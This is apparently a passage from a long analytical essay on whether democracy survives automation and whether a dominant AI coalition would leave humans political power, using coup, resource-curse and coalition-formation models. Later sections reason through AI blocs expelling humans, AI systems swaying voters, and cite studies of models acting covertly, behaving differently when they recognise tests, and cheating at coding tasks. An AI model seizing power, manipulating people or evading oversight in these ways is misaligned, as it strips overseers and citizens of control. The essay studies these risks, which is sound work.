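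The coup result also depends on owners who value their last pound as much as their first. Boix thinks that rich people mind taxes less as they get richer, and he cites research on every sovereign country since 1900 which found that high levels of development cancel the danger that inequality poses to democracy. This could make a large difference, because even a well-planned coup in the model carries a 5 per cent chance of losing everything. If doubling an owner's income made him only 7 per cent better off, the threshold with R at 20 per cent would rise from 24 to 52 per cent. (This is again a calculation from the model, and neither source makes it.)

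Owners may also have cheaper methods than a coup. Acemoglu and colleagues leave lobbying and campaign contributions for later work, but acknowledge that these could prevent a coup by making democracy less costly to the owners. The result would be the captured democracy that Acemoglu and Robinson described in 2008.

### Two views of what workers can still do

Garfinkel expects automation to make revolt less of a threat. In the 2026 model, however, automation leaves workers with less to lose and more to gain from revolting, so they are more likely to revolt and owners have more reason to repress them. The two predictions rest on different assumptions about workers' capacity to act.

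In the model, automation changes what workers want to do but not what they can do. If everyone with an opportunity to revolt takes it, a state that doesn't repress always falls, however many machines it has. Strikes play no part, because the people who might revolt are too small a share of the workforce for their absence to affect production. Garfinkel assumes that the state will have machines that can defeat a crowd and that nobody will need the crowd's work, so people's anger matters little.

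His assumption can be added to the model. Suppose that the economy is fully automated and that a revolt is hopeless four times out of five, however many people join. Owners who neither repress nor redistribute can then expect to keep 80 per cent of output, compared with 76 per cent if they repress. If the other numbers stay as before, even a small tax for public services would cost them more than the extra safety was worth. They would do best to leave the workers with nothing. (This calculation combines the two accounts and appears in neither.)

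The two accounts may describe successive stages. While crowds can still win, owners have a reason to buy surveillance systems and robot police, which may later prevent crowds from winning. So if a country has little unrest and little visible repression, its people might be content, or they might know that protest is useless. Workers have more bargaining power in the first stage, which is a reason to settle the rules for automated policing before it arrives. There is no direct evidence yet on how quickly a country would move from one stage to the other, and Acemoglu and colleagues call for systematic evidence on how automation affects politics.

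### Do states neglect citizens they do not need?

Democracy might also weaken without anyone planning a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states serve their citizens partly because states depend on them. Citizens pay taxes, staff the army and the police, and mostly obey the law without force. Soldiers can refuse an order, or stand aside while others overthrow the government. A state that gets its revenue from AI and its security from machines loses these reasons to serve its citizens, and competition with other states pushes it to adopt the machines anyway. Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI systems to draft and interpret laws that few people understood.

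Carvalho describes a more extreme version, which he presents as unlikely but catastrophic. A feudal lord needed peasants, a steward and a blacksmith, but a family that owned an automated car factory could convert it to make household robots, which would grow the family's food and make its clothes. The family would have no material interest in anyone else's health or education, and because it would pay no wages and sell nothing, the state would have little to tax. Carvalho therefore doubts that a universal basic income would follow automation, since the people paying for it would no longer need the people receiving it.

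Drago and Laine (2025) present the same idea in *The intelligence curse*. They argue that states and firms that can use AI to do their work lose the incentive to invest in ordinary people. The name comes from the resource curse, the theory that countries rich in oil or minerals tend to be worse governed because their rulers' income doesn't depend on the population.

Oil states are the nearest thing to a test of the claim. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2015) reviews hundreds of studies and concludes that oil tends to make authoritarian governments last longer. The main challenge comes from *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo 2011), which argues that comparing countries with and without oil can mislead because they differ in many other lasting ways. It instead follows individual countries between 1800 and 2006 and finds no systematic tendency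 for them to become less democratic as they rely more on oil and minerals.

Andersen and Ross replied that the curse is real but recent. Until the 1970s, foreign companies took much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then gained control of the industry, and a pronounced curse appears in the data from about 1980. Andersen and Ross argue that Haber and Menaldo missed it because they assumed that oil had the same effect for 200 years. The reply is persuasive because oil can free a ruler from depending on the population only if the ruler receives the money, which fits a recent curse better than a constant one.

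If Andersen and Ross are right, a government that lived on taxes from AI companies would closely resemble an oil state. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) accepts the comparison and recommends taxing AI early, before governments lose their incentive to look after people. But a later government could keep the tax and cancel the benefits, so the commitment problem remains. The paper also overstates the resource curse when it says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is not true of Saudi Arabia or Oman, whose governments have spent heavily on their citizens while giving them little say in government.

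Norway is the usual counterexample to the claim that oil wealth undermines democracy. It discovered its first large oil field in 1969, more than half a century after women there gained the vote on the same terms as men. It has remained a democracy and saved much of the oil money in a public fund. A formal model in Wiens (2013), *Natural Resources and Institutional Development*, fits this case. In the model, leaders who face few limits on their power when the revenue arrives have little incentive to accept limits later, so the outcome depends on whether those limits already exist. Present-day democracies would be in Norway's position, since their institutions are older than any income from AI.

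Ross's conclusion is also about how oil keeps dictators in power, not whether it destroys democracies. The oil evidence therefore gives fairly good support to the claim that a ruler with an independent income can avoid granting rights, but much less to the claim that citizens lose rights they already have.

Neither result settles what would happen under full automation. Norwegians still do most of the work in Norway, pay tax on their wages and serve in the army. Even the Gulf monarchies depend on human labour, much of it foreign. Oil has reduced some governments' need for taxpayers, but full automation could remove the need for people as taxpayers, workers and soldiers all at once, and no country has experienced that.

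### What could keep a democracy in place

Boix is more hopeful about rich democracies. He counts 69 cases between 1800 and 2007 in which a democracy became a dictatorship. Half happened in countries with an income per person below $2,500, another third in countries between $2,500 and $5,000, and none in countries above $10,000. He also argues that elections help a democracy recover from economic shocks, because politicians who fear losing office respond to voters hurt by a new technology before their discontent becomes dangerous. They might pay for retraining, for example, or restrict the technology.

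He expects this only if the shock is not too sudden and the people who own the technology do not control the politicians. The second condition already looks doubtful in the United States, where the richest 0.01 per cent of households gave 10 to 15 per cent of federal campaign contributions until the early 1990s and 40 per cent in 2012.

The historical record is also less reassuring than it looks, because every rich democracy in it needed its workers. Garfinkel argues that industry may have protected these democracies by making workers valuable, so wealth might not protect democracy where workers aren't needed. Wealth could still help by making redistribution cheap. If automation made an economy ten times larger, a 9 per cent tax shared equally would give everyone nine-tenths of today's average income. Even owners who could repress for 5 per cent of output would rather pay this tax than back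 a coup. But they might not trust voters to keep the tax that low, which is the commitment problem behind coups.

Owners might also disagree among themselves. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that a repressive state serves all owners equally, but a commander with an obedient automated army could take the owners' capital as easily as the workers' votes. Owners who foresaw this would have good reason to keep independent courts and regular elections to protect themselves from one another. This is an inference, since the model leaves out conflict between owners. Carvalho thinks that citizens may have to rely on rivalry within the elite, though he fears that AI will unite a narrow elite instead. Even a divided elite can settle disputes without letting everyone vote, as Britain's landowners often did through Parliament long before 1832.

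Carvalho's own proposals aim to prevent power from concentrating. He wants competition authorities to measure how much of the whole economy a person or company controls, including through chains of subsidiaries, and not just their share of one market. He would choose some legislators by lot, as ancient Athens chose its councils and juries, to protect the public's interests against a narrow elite. He also wants democracies other than the United States to build their own AI systems, so that American companies can't threaten to withdraw the machines that do those countries' work.

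Spreading the ownership of capital would directly reduce the conflict between owners and voters. Boix suggests a "universal basic capital", a fund that each person receives at birth and whose returns they can spend as adults. A tax on robots could pay for it. Someone with average wealth gains nothing from a tax whose revenue is shared equally. If nearly everyone held close to the average, voters would have little reason to demand high taxes and owners would have little reason to fear them.

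The weakness of this idea is that shares in a fund, like votes, are legal claims that an elite with its own army could cancel. Ordinary people's shares would be safer if they were in the same companies and funds as the elite's, since attacking them would then damage the elite's own holdings. Somebody also has to give up the capital first, and the theories suggest that owners are more likely to do so while they still need or fear workers.

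*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* observes that dictators have always needed a coalition of supporters to run the state and prevent uprisings. AI that followed a dictator's commands would end that need. The remaining proposal is for developers to build police and military systems that obey the law rather than any one commander. Such a system would refuse an order to cancel an election, as a soldier might. This would raise R in the 2026 model, because anyone planning a coup would first have to replace the machines.

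Somebody would have to check that the systems worked this way. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that insiders could hide instructions in military AI, that attackers could take control of it, and that a group outside the state could build an automated army from scratch. Systems that obeyed the law would also enforce laws that restrict voting. They might have stopped Louis-Napoleon's coup in 1851, but they would also have enforced the 1850 law that took the vote from many French workers. Developers could tell the systems to disregard laws that violate the constitution. But if the systems decided which laws those were, humans would have given them some of the power to decide who can vote.

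## Would a dominant AI coalition leave humans their political power?

Theories of the franchise offer several reasons why an elite might share power. The pessimistic argument is that none of them would apply to a dominant AI coalition, so humans could not count on keeping their votes. It has four premises:

- Humans could not threaten the coalition.
- No faction of AI systems would need human support.
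- Promises made before the coalition took power would not bind it.
- Its members would not value human self-rule for its own sake.

This version of the argument is an inference from theories about human elites. If all four premises are true, humans keep the vote only while abolishing it is more trouble than it is worth. If one premise is false, humans have some protection, but what they can expect to keep depends on which premise it is, because a ruler who fears people will give them different things from a ruler who likes them.

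### What humans could still threaten

Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work. As computing power grows, computers take over every task that growth depends on, and people may keep some of the rest. Wages come to equal the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work. Labour's share of national income falls towards zero, and a general strike would then stop only a small part of output.

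Violence is a more serious threat. Guive Assadi, a writer who works for an AI company, argues in an interview with Filan (2026), *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, that weak groups often do heavy damage in wars they lose, as insurgents do. Filan adds that as the AI systems' possessions become more valuable, humans can more easily destroy something valuable, though the systems might also be better at guarding them. Bales expects humans to fight back with whatever AI systems they still control. He also considers a future in which humans have weapons so destructive, and so well protected against a first strike, that seizing the Earth would not be worth the risk.

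A threat only to destroy things gives the coalition a reason not to starve humans, but little reason to let them keep political power. Unlike the poor in the revolt model, humans would gain nothing by doing so. The threat is much more believable from people who have already lost everything, so a coalition that kept humans reasonably comfortable could expect them not to carry it out.

The first premise is therefore mostly true, and partly by definition, since a coalition that humans could defeat would not be dominant.

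### Using human strength while it lasts

Humans are far stronger than AI systems today because they own the data centres, command the armies and write the laws. If that strength is temporary, their position resembles that of the poor in Acemoglu and Robinson's model when the threat of revolution is high. The poor can demand a great deal during such a period, but very little once the threat has passed.

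In the earlier numerical example, a single transfer gives a poor person an average income of 0.28 if no other dangerous period follows, compared with 0.55 from a permanent vote. By the same reasoning, humans should seek binding institutions while they can still refuse to hand over control, rather than accept a promise that AI systems will share their wealth later.

The weakness in this advice is that the model treats the vote as permanent. The next table supposes instead that the elite might cancel it after any period. (The figures extend the earlier example and are not Acemoglu and Robinson's.)

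| Chance that the elite cancels the vote after each period | Average income of a poor person who accepts the vote |
|---|---|
| None | 0.55 |
| 2 per cent | 0.50 |
| 10 per cent | 0.41 |
| 50 per cent | 0.30 |
| Certain | 0.28 |

A vote that the elite will cancel as soon as the danger passes is worth the same as the single transfer. In the example a revolt was worth 0.50, so the poor should accept the vote rather than revolt only if the chance of losing it is at most about 2 per cent per period.

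Whether humans would keep the vote depends on who would defend it later. Black voters in Louisiana lost the vote after the federal government stopped defending it. Even a strict constitution would give humans little protection if the coalition controlled the courts and the police. The third premise is true of any promise that nothing enforces.

Humans would therefore need a safeguard that still worked after they had lost their own power. It could be physical, such as human control over the electricity supply to data centres, although a capable coalition could build its own power stations. Otherwise, the safeguard would have to depend on some AI systems either needing humans or wanting them to govern themselves.

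### When a ruling coalition keeps a weak member

Bales points out that if several AI systems compete for power, humans might ally with some of them against others. Whether such an alliance would be worth joining depends on what the allies could do to each other afterwards. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2008) study this problem in *Coalition Formation in Non-democracies*, which models groups that can't make binding promises to one another.

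Each group in the model has a fixed amount of actual power. Votes add to it only if they change what the group can do. When the rule is a simple majority of power, any coalition with more than half of the total can expel everyone else, and the expelled groups lose their power for good. The remaining groups can then expel one another in the same way. Each group wants above all to avoid expulsion. Among coalitions that include it, the group prefers the one with the least total power, because its share of the spoils grows with its share of the coalition's power.

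A coalition is stable if no part of it could expel the rest and then be stable itself. A single group is always stable, but two groups of unequal power never are, because the stronger has more than half of their combined power and would expel the weaker. The ruling coalition is the least powerful stable coalition that holds more than half of all the power in society. If no coalition smaller than the whole society qualifies, everyone stays.

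Applying this to humans and AI systems is an inference. Suppose that two AI blocs have 4 and 5 units of power and humans have 2. The total is 11, so a coalition needs more than 5.5, which takes at least two groups. But in any pair, the stronger partner could then expel the weaker one, so the weaker one refuses to join. All three groups therefore stay. The bloc of 4 needs humans in the coalition because, without them, the bloc of 5 would have more than half of the remaining 9 units and could expel it.

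If human power falls below 1, the total falls below 10, and the bloc of 5 then has more than half and rules alone. The bloc of 4 would lose its power along with the humans, so it has a strong interest in keeping human power from falling below 1.

Now suppose three AI blocs have 3, 4 and 5 units, and humans have 0.1. The blocs have 12 units between them. None has more than 6, and any pair would break up, so the three are stable together. They can expel the humans without any bloc fearing that it will be next.

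The outcome with three AI blocs changes in an unexpected way as humans become stronger:

| Human power | Ruling coalition when the AI blocs have 3, 4 and 5 |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | All three AI blocs, without humans |
| 1 to 5 | Humans and the two weaker AI blocs, without the strongest |
| 5 to 12 | All three AI blocs, without humans |
| Above 12 | Humans alone |

The table leaves out exact ties, because two groups with equal power can form a stable pair. Humans have a place in government when they hold 1 unit of power out of 13, but lose it when they hold 6 out of 18. In the second case, the AI blocs would rather rule with one another than with a partner stronger than any of them. More power helps humans only if it makes them useful to a coalition that could not hold together without them.

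Such a place would be precarious. In the example with two AI blocs, the larger one needs to grow by only a little over a fifth, from 5 to 6.1, to rule alone. A bloc that could copy itself onto new hardware might grow that much quickly.

Humans would also lose their place if AI systems became better at protecting themselves from one another. Suppose that expelling a partner takes 60 per cent of the power instead of a bare majority. The AI blocs of 5 and 4 can then join to expel the humans, who have 2 units and were pivotal under the old rule. The bloc of 5 would hold only 56 per cent of the remaining power, which is too little to expel the bloc of 4 afterwards. Human influence in this example depends on distrust between the AI blocs.

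In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi discusses a technology that could remove that distrust: a "treaty bot", an AI system that rivals build together to enforce an agreement between them. He doubts that they would always work, since one party could hide a back door in the design that a less skilled party might not find. AI systems might also try to prove their intentions by letting others inspect their internal workings, but he notes that these are opaque even to the systems themselves. If he is wrong on either point, AI blocs would find it easier to do without humans.

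The model assumes that power is fixed and known, that a coalition can expel a group without losing anything, and that the boundaries between groups are clear. *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (Kulveit, 2026) observes that AI systems might copy, split or merge, and that their natural boundaries are an open question. Humans would not act as one bloc either. The second premise can therefore be false, but only under a particular balance of power that neither humans nor AI systems could easily maintain.

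### Whether AI systems would protect humans to protect themselves

Several writers expect AI systems to respect human rights for a different reason: violating them would endanger the systems' own rights. The economist Robin Hanson gave an early version of this argument in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), which compares living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire to. A retiree has few skills to sell and cares mostly that the locals are "law-abiding enough to respect our property rights." Hanson thinks a law acceptable to both sides matters more than whether robots share human values.

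His follow-up, *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* (2009), makes the strongest form of the claim. Everyone else could agree to kill retirees and take their savings, but they don't. Organising it would take a lot of effort, and the victims' friends and business partners would hear of the plan and resist. Above all, preying on one small group would make it easier to prey on another, so everyone would have more reason to fear being next.

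In *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, Katja Grace describes law as a commitment by a very large group to side with whoever is being dominated in a smaller conflict. She argues that this might work even among agents with no sympathy for one another, because anyone who wants to break the commitment has to recruit a majority, and each person they approach could report them. The larger the conspiracy grows, the more likely somebody is to notice it.

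Assadi adds a reason for AI systems to identify with humans who no longer work. He assumes that AI systems can own property, as Salib and Goldstein also propose, but unlike them he doesn't assume that the systems will want to hire people. Newer systems will keep replacing older ones, so a system that is productive today will one day be obsolete and living off its savings, just as humans would be. It has reason, then, to oppose any rule that allows others to rob the unproductive. Filan objects that engineers might keep upgrading a system so that it never becomes obsolete. Assadi replies that humans might be upgraded too, but Filan thinks a brain would be much harder to upgrade than software.

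In the coalition model, the fear of being next is justified in one of the two examples. If AI blocs with 4 and 5 units of power expelled humans with 2, the bloc of 4 would be expelled next. But blocs of 3, 4 and 5 could expel very weak humans and remain safe from one another. Hanson's argument depends on each breach of the law making the next one easier. In the model, past breaches matter only through their effect on the power that remains, and each group considers only who could expel it now.

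Real societies seem more peaceful than the model implies. Assadi's example is Alaska, whose property is worth roughly a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could amend the constitution, take everything and win any war that followed, but nobody proposes it. This is some evidence for Hanson's side, though Americans also care about Alaskans and can imagine being in their position. Grace accepts that compassion, rather than law, may keep retirees safe. She suggests that the treatment of hated minorities is a better test. Her impression is that they fare badly but usually better than they would without law, though she says she hasn't studied this extensively.

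Members of a coalition have the least reason to fear being next when a clear line separates them from the group losing its rights or property. Grace warns that a clear line between humans and AI systems would make robbing humans look like a special case that doesn't threaten AI systems. White voters in Louisiana drew such a line around themselves in 1898 and were mostly right to expect it to hold. Simon Lermen, in *On Owning Galaxies*, similarly argues that AI systems might agree to respect one another's property without including humans in the agreement.

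Hanson's remedy is to blur the line between humans and AI systems. In *Chalmers Reply #2* he recommends that the two groups keep peace with each other through the same institutions that keep peace within each group. Grace would also like to see a wide variety of robots, and mixtures of robot and human, so that nobody could say where the law should stop applying. Assadi thinks blurring the line depends on AI systems joining human society gradually, and he gives only a 5 to 10 per cent chance of a sudden, software-only explosion in AI capability. He published that estimate no later than January 2026, and rapid progress since then makes a long period of gradual mixing harder to count on.

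Even where the argument works, it protects property much better than votes. Assadi's main evidence is the collapse of the Russian economy after the Bolsheviks seized land and factories in 1918. He reports that industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent, although a civil war was also going on. People stop working and investing when they expect to lose what they produce. No similar collapse followed when Louisiana took the vote from most of its Black citizens. An AI coalition could therefore abolish human voting while leaving property alone, and its own members would have no reason to stop investing. Hanson's comparison also supports this, since a British pensioner who retires to Spain can own a flat there but can't vote for the Spanish parliament.

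### Becoming poorer relative to AI systems but not worse off

In a January 2025 discussion with Kulveit and colleagues about their paper, Matthew Barnett argued that humans could lose most of their power and still do well. His main example is the landed aristocracy, which lost its dominance during the Industrial Revolution. Many aristocrats stayed rich because industry created new wealth rather than simply taking theirs. Humans could likewise live on land, shares and other property while AI systems came to own most of a much larger economy. Barnett adds that AI systems may have moral claims of their own, so the loss of human dominance might be good overall.

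A calculation with invented growth rates shows how this could happen. Suppose humans start with 90 per cent of all wealth and AI systems own the rest. Human wealth grows by 3 per cent a year and the AI systems' wealth by 10 per cent. After a century humans are 19 times richer than they were, but they own little more than 1 per cent of the total.

Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, and they accept that it might come with general prosperity. They also describe how the disempowerment could become absolute. Humans need scarce resources, such as land, energy and raw materials, that AI systems could also use. If humans held 1 per cent of the world's wealth, they would bid for farmland against buyers with the other 99 per cent. Food prices could rise faster than human incomes even while total output grew. This could happen without anyone breaking a law, but humans with effective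 votes could prevent it by reserving land for food.

Barnett answers that law would protect humans, as it protects each person today from the much greater combined power of everyone else. In a 2026 essay, Kulveit disputes the underlying assumption that property will be secure. A property right is often just an entry in a database run by a state or a company, and it means something only while somebody is able and willing to enforce it, so assuming that property will be secure also means assuming something about who governs.

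The history of aristocracies fits both views. British landowners lost their dominance slowly and many kept their estates, while Russian landowners lost nearly everything within a few years of 1917. The outcomes differed because of who took power and what the new rulers wanted, and we can't infer either about AI systems from Barnett's analogy. He is right that a group can lose power and stay rich, so humans might be comfortable without political power, but that is no reason to expect them to keep it.

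Kulveit also suggests that humans could lose power while keeping all their votes. He compares humans among far more capable systems to a five-year-old among adults. Parents can usually change what a child wants, often just by explaining consequences or offering something new. If AI systems could do this to voters, elections would still be free and fair, but the results would mostly reflect what the systems had led people to want. Kulveit tentatively proposes a law to shield human minds from some kinds of influence, as existing law does for children. Such a law would again need someone to enforce it.

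### Training the future elite to want human self-rule

Humans are training the AI systems that might one day rule them, so they have some influence over those systems' goals. This is the largest difference from the cases that the franchise theories were built to explain. In every historical case, the excluded group faced an elite whose wishes it had not chosen. Farm labourers could petition landlords or burn their hayricks, but they couldn't decide what the landlords' heirs would care about.

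If training worked, it could replace human leverage. A coalition that wanted humans to govern themselves would let them keep their votes even if it faced no threat and needed no allies. Training would also solve the commitment problem, because people can believe a promise if whoever makes it will still want to keep it after gaining power.

A dominant AI coalition that cared only about human welfare might overrule an election whenever it thought voters had chosen badly. To protect the vote, the systems would have to value people's right to decide enough to accept decisions they considered mistaken. They would also have to pass this value on to their successors, since later systems may be trained mostly by earlier ones.

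A single AI bloc with a weak preference for human self-rule might be enough to protect humans, as long as the other blocs still distrusted each other. In the example with AI blocs of 3, 4 and 5 and humans with 0.1, keeping the humans costs each bloc less than 1 per cent of its share of the spoils. If any one bloc refuses to join a coalition without humans, the other two can't form a stable pair, and the humans stay. This is a calculation from the model, with spoils divided in proportion to power.

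A dominant AI coalition would give up little by allowing this kind of human self-rule because the humans would have little power. A rich coalition would lose almost nothing by letting humans decide how to run their own towns, but it could lose a great deal by letting them decide how it used most of the world's energy. AI systems with a weak preference for human self-rule would probably allow only the first.

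Experiments in 2025 showed that training can greatly change how AI systems behave but doesn't reliably give them the intended values. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model to follow written principles against covert action, such as secretly withholding information. The rate of covert action in their tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. Part of the improvement may have come from the model recognising that it was being tested, because covert action was more common when it didn't recognise this. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. It then gave harmful answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, and in some of them it said that AI should enslave humans. These models are now old, but the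 experiments show that training can change behaviour well beyond what the trainers intended.

In the discussion of *On Owning Galaxies*, the writer Scott Alexander argues that if AI systems stay under control at all, it may be because they follow a specification, the document in which a company sets out how its models should behave. Such systems would obey the law and defer to some human oversight, so existing governments might survive. Lermen replies that companies wrote these documents for chatbots, and that a system may follow the rules in familiar situations but stop following them when it has a chance to take over. Another participant cites 2025 results in which models that learned to cheat at coding tasks became worse behaved in general, though changing the instructions during training greatly reduced the problem.

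Lermen's objection is hard to answer by experiment, because researchers can test how a system behaves when it believes it has power, but not how it behaves when nobody could correct it. The fourth premise is therefore the least certain. It is also the one humans can do most about before a coalition exists, though in practice a few companies choose AI systems' values, and they might prefer loyalty to themselves.

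### Whether AI power has to come at human expense

Everything so far assumes that a powerful coalition would want to use its power in ways that conflict with human votes, which Bales questions. He distinguishes power over people, the ability to make them do things, from the power to achieve goals in general. For example, a researcher who cures cancer gains money and influence, and the patients gain too. The usual argument that AI systems will seek power is about the power to achieve goals, so it doesn't follow that humans must lose whatever the systems gain.

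The answer depends largely on how broad the AI systems' goals are. A system whose only goal is to give good advice on a share trade within the next minute has no use for control over governments. But if its goal is to make as much money as possible, with no limit of time or scale, it might have reason to remove even minor human interference. Bales considers it an open question whether AI systems will have goals this broad. If they don't, a coalition might have no interest in most political decisions and leave them to humans.

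He also argues that AI systems would have reason to control people only within a certain range of ability. Systems below that range are too weak to control people, while those above it would gain nothing from human labour and face no danger from humans. A coalition that had passed beyond the range might leave humans alone, or it might have ruled them only temporarily on the way there. Bales calls the range a Goldilocks zone and thinks it might not exist, because any system strong enough to control humans might already have no need to.

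A coalition that doesn't fear or need humans has no reason to cancel their elections, but it also has no reason to obey the results. A system with unlimited goals could still have reason to take the land and energy that humans use, even if it had no reason to control them. Bales concludes that the most extreme forms of disempowerment require very strong assumptions about AI, and that the evidence for those assumptions is speculative.

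He describes one future in which humans keep most of the Earth's resources while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. Humans would govern their own affairs but have no say in the wider direction of events. He treats this as a form of disenfranchisement but leaves open how bad it would be. People voting for a town council or a national government might notice little change.

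### Four ways it could turn out

The models don't lead to a single prediction, because they favour different outcomes under different conditions.

| Outcome | What humans have | Conditions that favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Real power | Votes that decide important matters, including some that the coalition cares about | Humans are pivotal between AI blocs, or enough AI systems value human self-rule even when it is costly |
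| Votes without effect | Regular elections, with the important decisions made elsewhere | Abolishing elections would cause more trouble than ignoring them, or AI systems can sway or outnumber human voters |
| Welfare without votes | Income, property and safety, but no formal say | AI systems care about human well-being or want property to be secure, and human votes would get in their way |
| Neither | No vote and no secure livelihood | AI blocs are stable without humans, want the resources that humans use, and don't care about them |

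If the pessimistic argument is right on all four points, then in the long run humans will either keep votes that have no effect or lose everything, depending on whether the coalition wants what humans have. Humans could lose their votes but keep their welfare only if AI systems had some concern for them or were afraid to break a shared law of property.

The easiest outcome to reach from today's democracies is one where humans keep their votes but the votes have no effect. Nobody would have to repeal a law or overturn an election, so people would have no clear moment to resist, and a coalition that wanted to avoid trouble would have good reason to prefer this outcome. It could also last a long time, as the voting rights of frail and disabled people have.

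Real power is the hardest to sustain. A balance between AI blocs could give it to humans for a while, but that would shift whenever one bloc grew faster than the others. Shared values could last longer, although humans would then have their votes at the coalition's discretion. Bales notes that some philosophers count that as domination even if the coalition never interferes.

People living under a dominant AI coalition might find it hard to tell whether their votes had any real effect, since there would be campaigns, ballots and a peaceful count either way. The best evidence would be the coalition giving up something it badly wanted after humans voted against it.
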